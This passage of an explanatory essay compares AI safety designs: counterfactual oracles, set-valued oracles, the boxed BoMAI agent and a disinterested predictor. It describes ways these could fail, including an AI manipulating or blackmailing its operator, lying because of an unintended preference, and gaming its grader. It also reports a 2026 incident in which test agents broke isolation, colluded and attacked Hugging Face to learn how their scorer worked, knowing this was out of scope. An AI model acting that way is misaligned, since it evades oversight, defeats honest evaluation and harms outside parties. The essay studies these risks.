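In general, the reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the forecast, *F* is the quantity it concerns, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score when they state what they really expect. The oracle therefore does best by stating the value of *F* it expects if an erasure happens. Its forecast can't change that value, because nobody reads an erased forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* makes the same point with a diagram of two worlds,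 in which nothing in the actual world affects the reward.

This argument applies to answers of any length. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions under a single erasure draw, and the oracle's reward is the sum of its scores. By the bound from random answers, such a long output could still do enormous harm, but the design is supposed to leave the oracle with no reason to do any.

### What the erased cases have to measure

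The automatic system must be able to grade an answer that nobody has read. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. A laboratory could meet this condition for its eight compounds by agreeing to test any compound whose forecast the device erased. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, it would have to run about one test for every hundred forecasts.

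Inventions are much harder to grade. If the keepers ask for a new drug, the automatic system has to make and test a substance whose design nobody has read. The oracle would then affect the outside world in exactly the cases where it can earn a reward. The keepers could get some inventions indirectly by asking for a forecast of what a medical journal will print next year, but only those that people would have discovered anyway.

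The keepers also have to do without each erased forecast. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if 1 per cent of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. The keepers then lose no real forecasts, but the designers must be able to control what the AI imagines. The paper also explains why this kind of forecast suits warnings. People want to act on a warning of disaster and prevent it, which would make the warning false, so an oracle rewarded for being right in the actual world has a reason to avoid such warnings.

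For other questions, a forecast that ignores its own effect can mislead people. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the network published a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

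In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to forecasts that assume nobody will read them, because anyone reading one knows the assumption is false. He would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but then several answers may come true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, so an oracle free to pick any of the three would determine her company's chance of success.

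Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the value that would result if the oracle declined to answer. It then adds the values that would result from announcing those already included, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For the imaginary company this gives 6, then 7.8, then 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This assumes that investors respond to a range about as they would to some figure within it. The rule leaves the oracle no choice among answers that would come true. But the AI still has to estimate how people would react to each possible announcement, and the keepers can check only the estimate for the announcement they actually make.

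### An operator locked in with the AI

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a boxed AI that could hold a conversation and propose inventions. A human operator enters a sealed room containing the computer, and the door locks behind him. The AI's text appears on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When he presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. Each episode also has a time limit.

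BoMAI chooses its output to maximize its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to reward in later episodes. Even if it could persuade the operator to go home and build it a robot body, the robot would not help it, because it would already have received all of the current episode's reward by the time he left the room.

Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. One is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, a second person who sometimes chooses its actions so that it can learn. BoMAI consults the mentor less and less over time. The proof assumes that BoMAI starts with a set of hypotheses that includes a correct description of its world and of the mentor's behaviour. The set has to be vast to meet that assumption, and BoMAI has to do calculations with every hypothesis in it.

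The other result deals with a loophole that arises because the computer stores each reward in its memory. BoMAI might infer that the stored number is what counts, and then try to trick the operator into starting, after he leaves, a process that changes it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience contains no evidence against that inference.

To close the loophole, the designers make BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating everything outside the room as frozen until the door opens. An AI that plans with such a model expects no gain from influencing the outside world. According to the theorem, if the memory penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will almost certainly eventually plan only with models in which its actions can't affect its current rewards through the outside world. The theorem assumes that any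 accurate model without that property needs more memory than a perfectly accurate description of the true situation. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that larger ones tended to need larger networks, which they called preliminary evidence.

The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this will take or cover what BoMAI does in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues expected BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. They called the algorithm "wildly intractable" because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

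Even if everything works as designed, BoMAI still has a reason to manipulate the operator, because he decides its reward. It does best with a solution that convinces him, whether or not the solution is correct. Cohen and colleagues didn't consider this dangerous, because if a proposal turned out to be faulty, a better-informed team could go in and ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against its next one. That works for a cure that fails in a clinical trial, but less well for a blueprint whose faults appear only after people have built the machine, when the outcome no longer affects BoMAI's reward.

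They also considered blackmail, in which the AI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets high marks. The AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after he leaves, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

### Whether a trained system wants only its reward

Both designs assume that the AI pursues the specified reward and nothing else. BoMAI pursues only its reward by definition, since its algorithm calculates which actions will earn the most reward. But developers of current systems adjust a network until it scores well, and a network can score well while having other goals, or goals that only roughly match the reward.

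A slight unintended preference could make the counterfactual oracle lie. In the bank example, honesty earns the oracle only 0.0081 more than lying (0.0091 against 0.001). Suppose that training also left it with a liking for bank runs, with each run worth *v* on a scale where a perfect graded forecast is worth 1. People read its forecast 99 per cent of the time, and announcing that a run is certain then raises the chance of one from 10 to 100 per cent. Lying therefore gains the oracle an average of 0.99 × 0.9 × *v* from extra runs, which is more than it loses in score once *v* exceeds about 0.009. If the keepers erased half of the forecasts, *v* would have to exceed 0.9. Erasing more forecasts makes the design more robust but leaves the keepers fewer to read.

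*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that AI systems deceive people and act to preserve themselves, and cases where systems recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Even without an extra goal such as self-preservation, a system can cause trouble through reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to get a high score.

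In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported in a separate summary of the same title that this was the most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning.

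The agents already had a way to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents' only goal was to pass the test, but that goal gave them a reason to break out of it, because they thought useful information about the scorer was outside. They realised that the attack was out of scope, but most of those already communicating joined anyway.

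The case suggests a weakness in the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the automatic grading system. After an erasure, only that system processes the answer, so the oracle could earn full marks for a worthless forecast by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A long answer gives it more room to do this than a single number does. The keepers therefore still have a reason to prefer short answers, even though the oracle gains nothing by persuading a person.

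The attack is weaker evidence against BoMAI. OpenAI's agents could reach the internet, whereas BoMAI has no connection to the outside and gets its rewards from someone inside the room. But some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information, and that behavior would undermine any design based on rewards for a single episode. Christiano had argued that no AI would accept a punishment to help another one, and BoMAI's safety similarly depends on its never giving up reward for the sake of a later episode.

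Many of the agents may have thought they had little to lose. METR found that the agents recruiting others often approached those that had nearly used up their budgets, and told one that its score was already worthless. A researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have helped one another out of habit.

METR's findings have important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They caught some of the systems' mistakes and expected that they had missed others. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour. The answer matters for designs that try to stop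 unwanted goals from forming.

### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its fixed training data records most human writing as claims, such as "this author wrote that the drug is safe", and leaves whether the drug is safe as a separate question. This should make the predictor less likely to imitate what people say, including their goals and deceptions. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for unread answers, the predictor gets no reward for any answer it gives in use. The developers also never choose between versions of it based on what happens after people use its answers.

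Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues proved that the probability of this is at most *C* × *R*. They group possible predictors by how well they perform in training, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

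Nobody has measured *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because no training signal favours such a pattern. Critics worry that training could produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal of its own. The reply is that an inner optimiser would still need the same rare pattern of errors to do harm. This is plausible if the errors are independent of everything that training rewards, but a single hidden goal could produce many coordinated errors at once. The paper also sets requirements for processing the training data but gives no complete algorithm that meets them.

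The guarantee doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of AI agents built around one. It also doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken prediction could easily cause, such as the release of an AI whose keepers will let it out after one "yes" answer.
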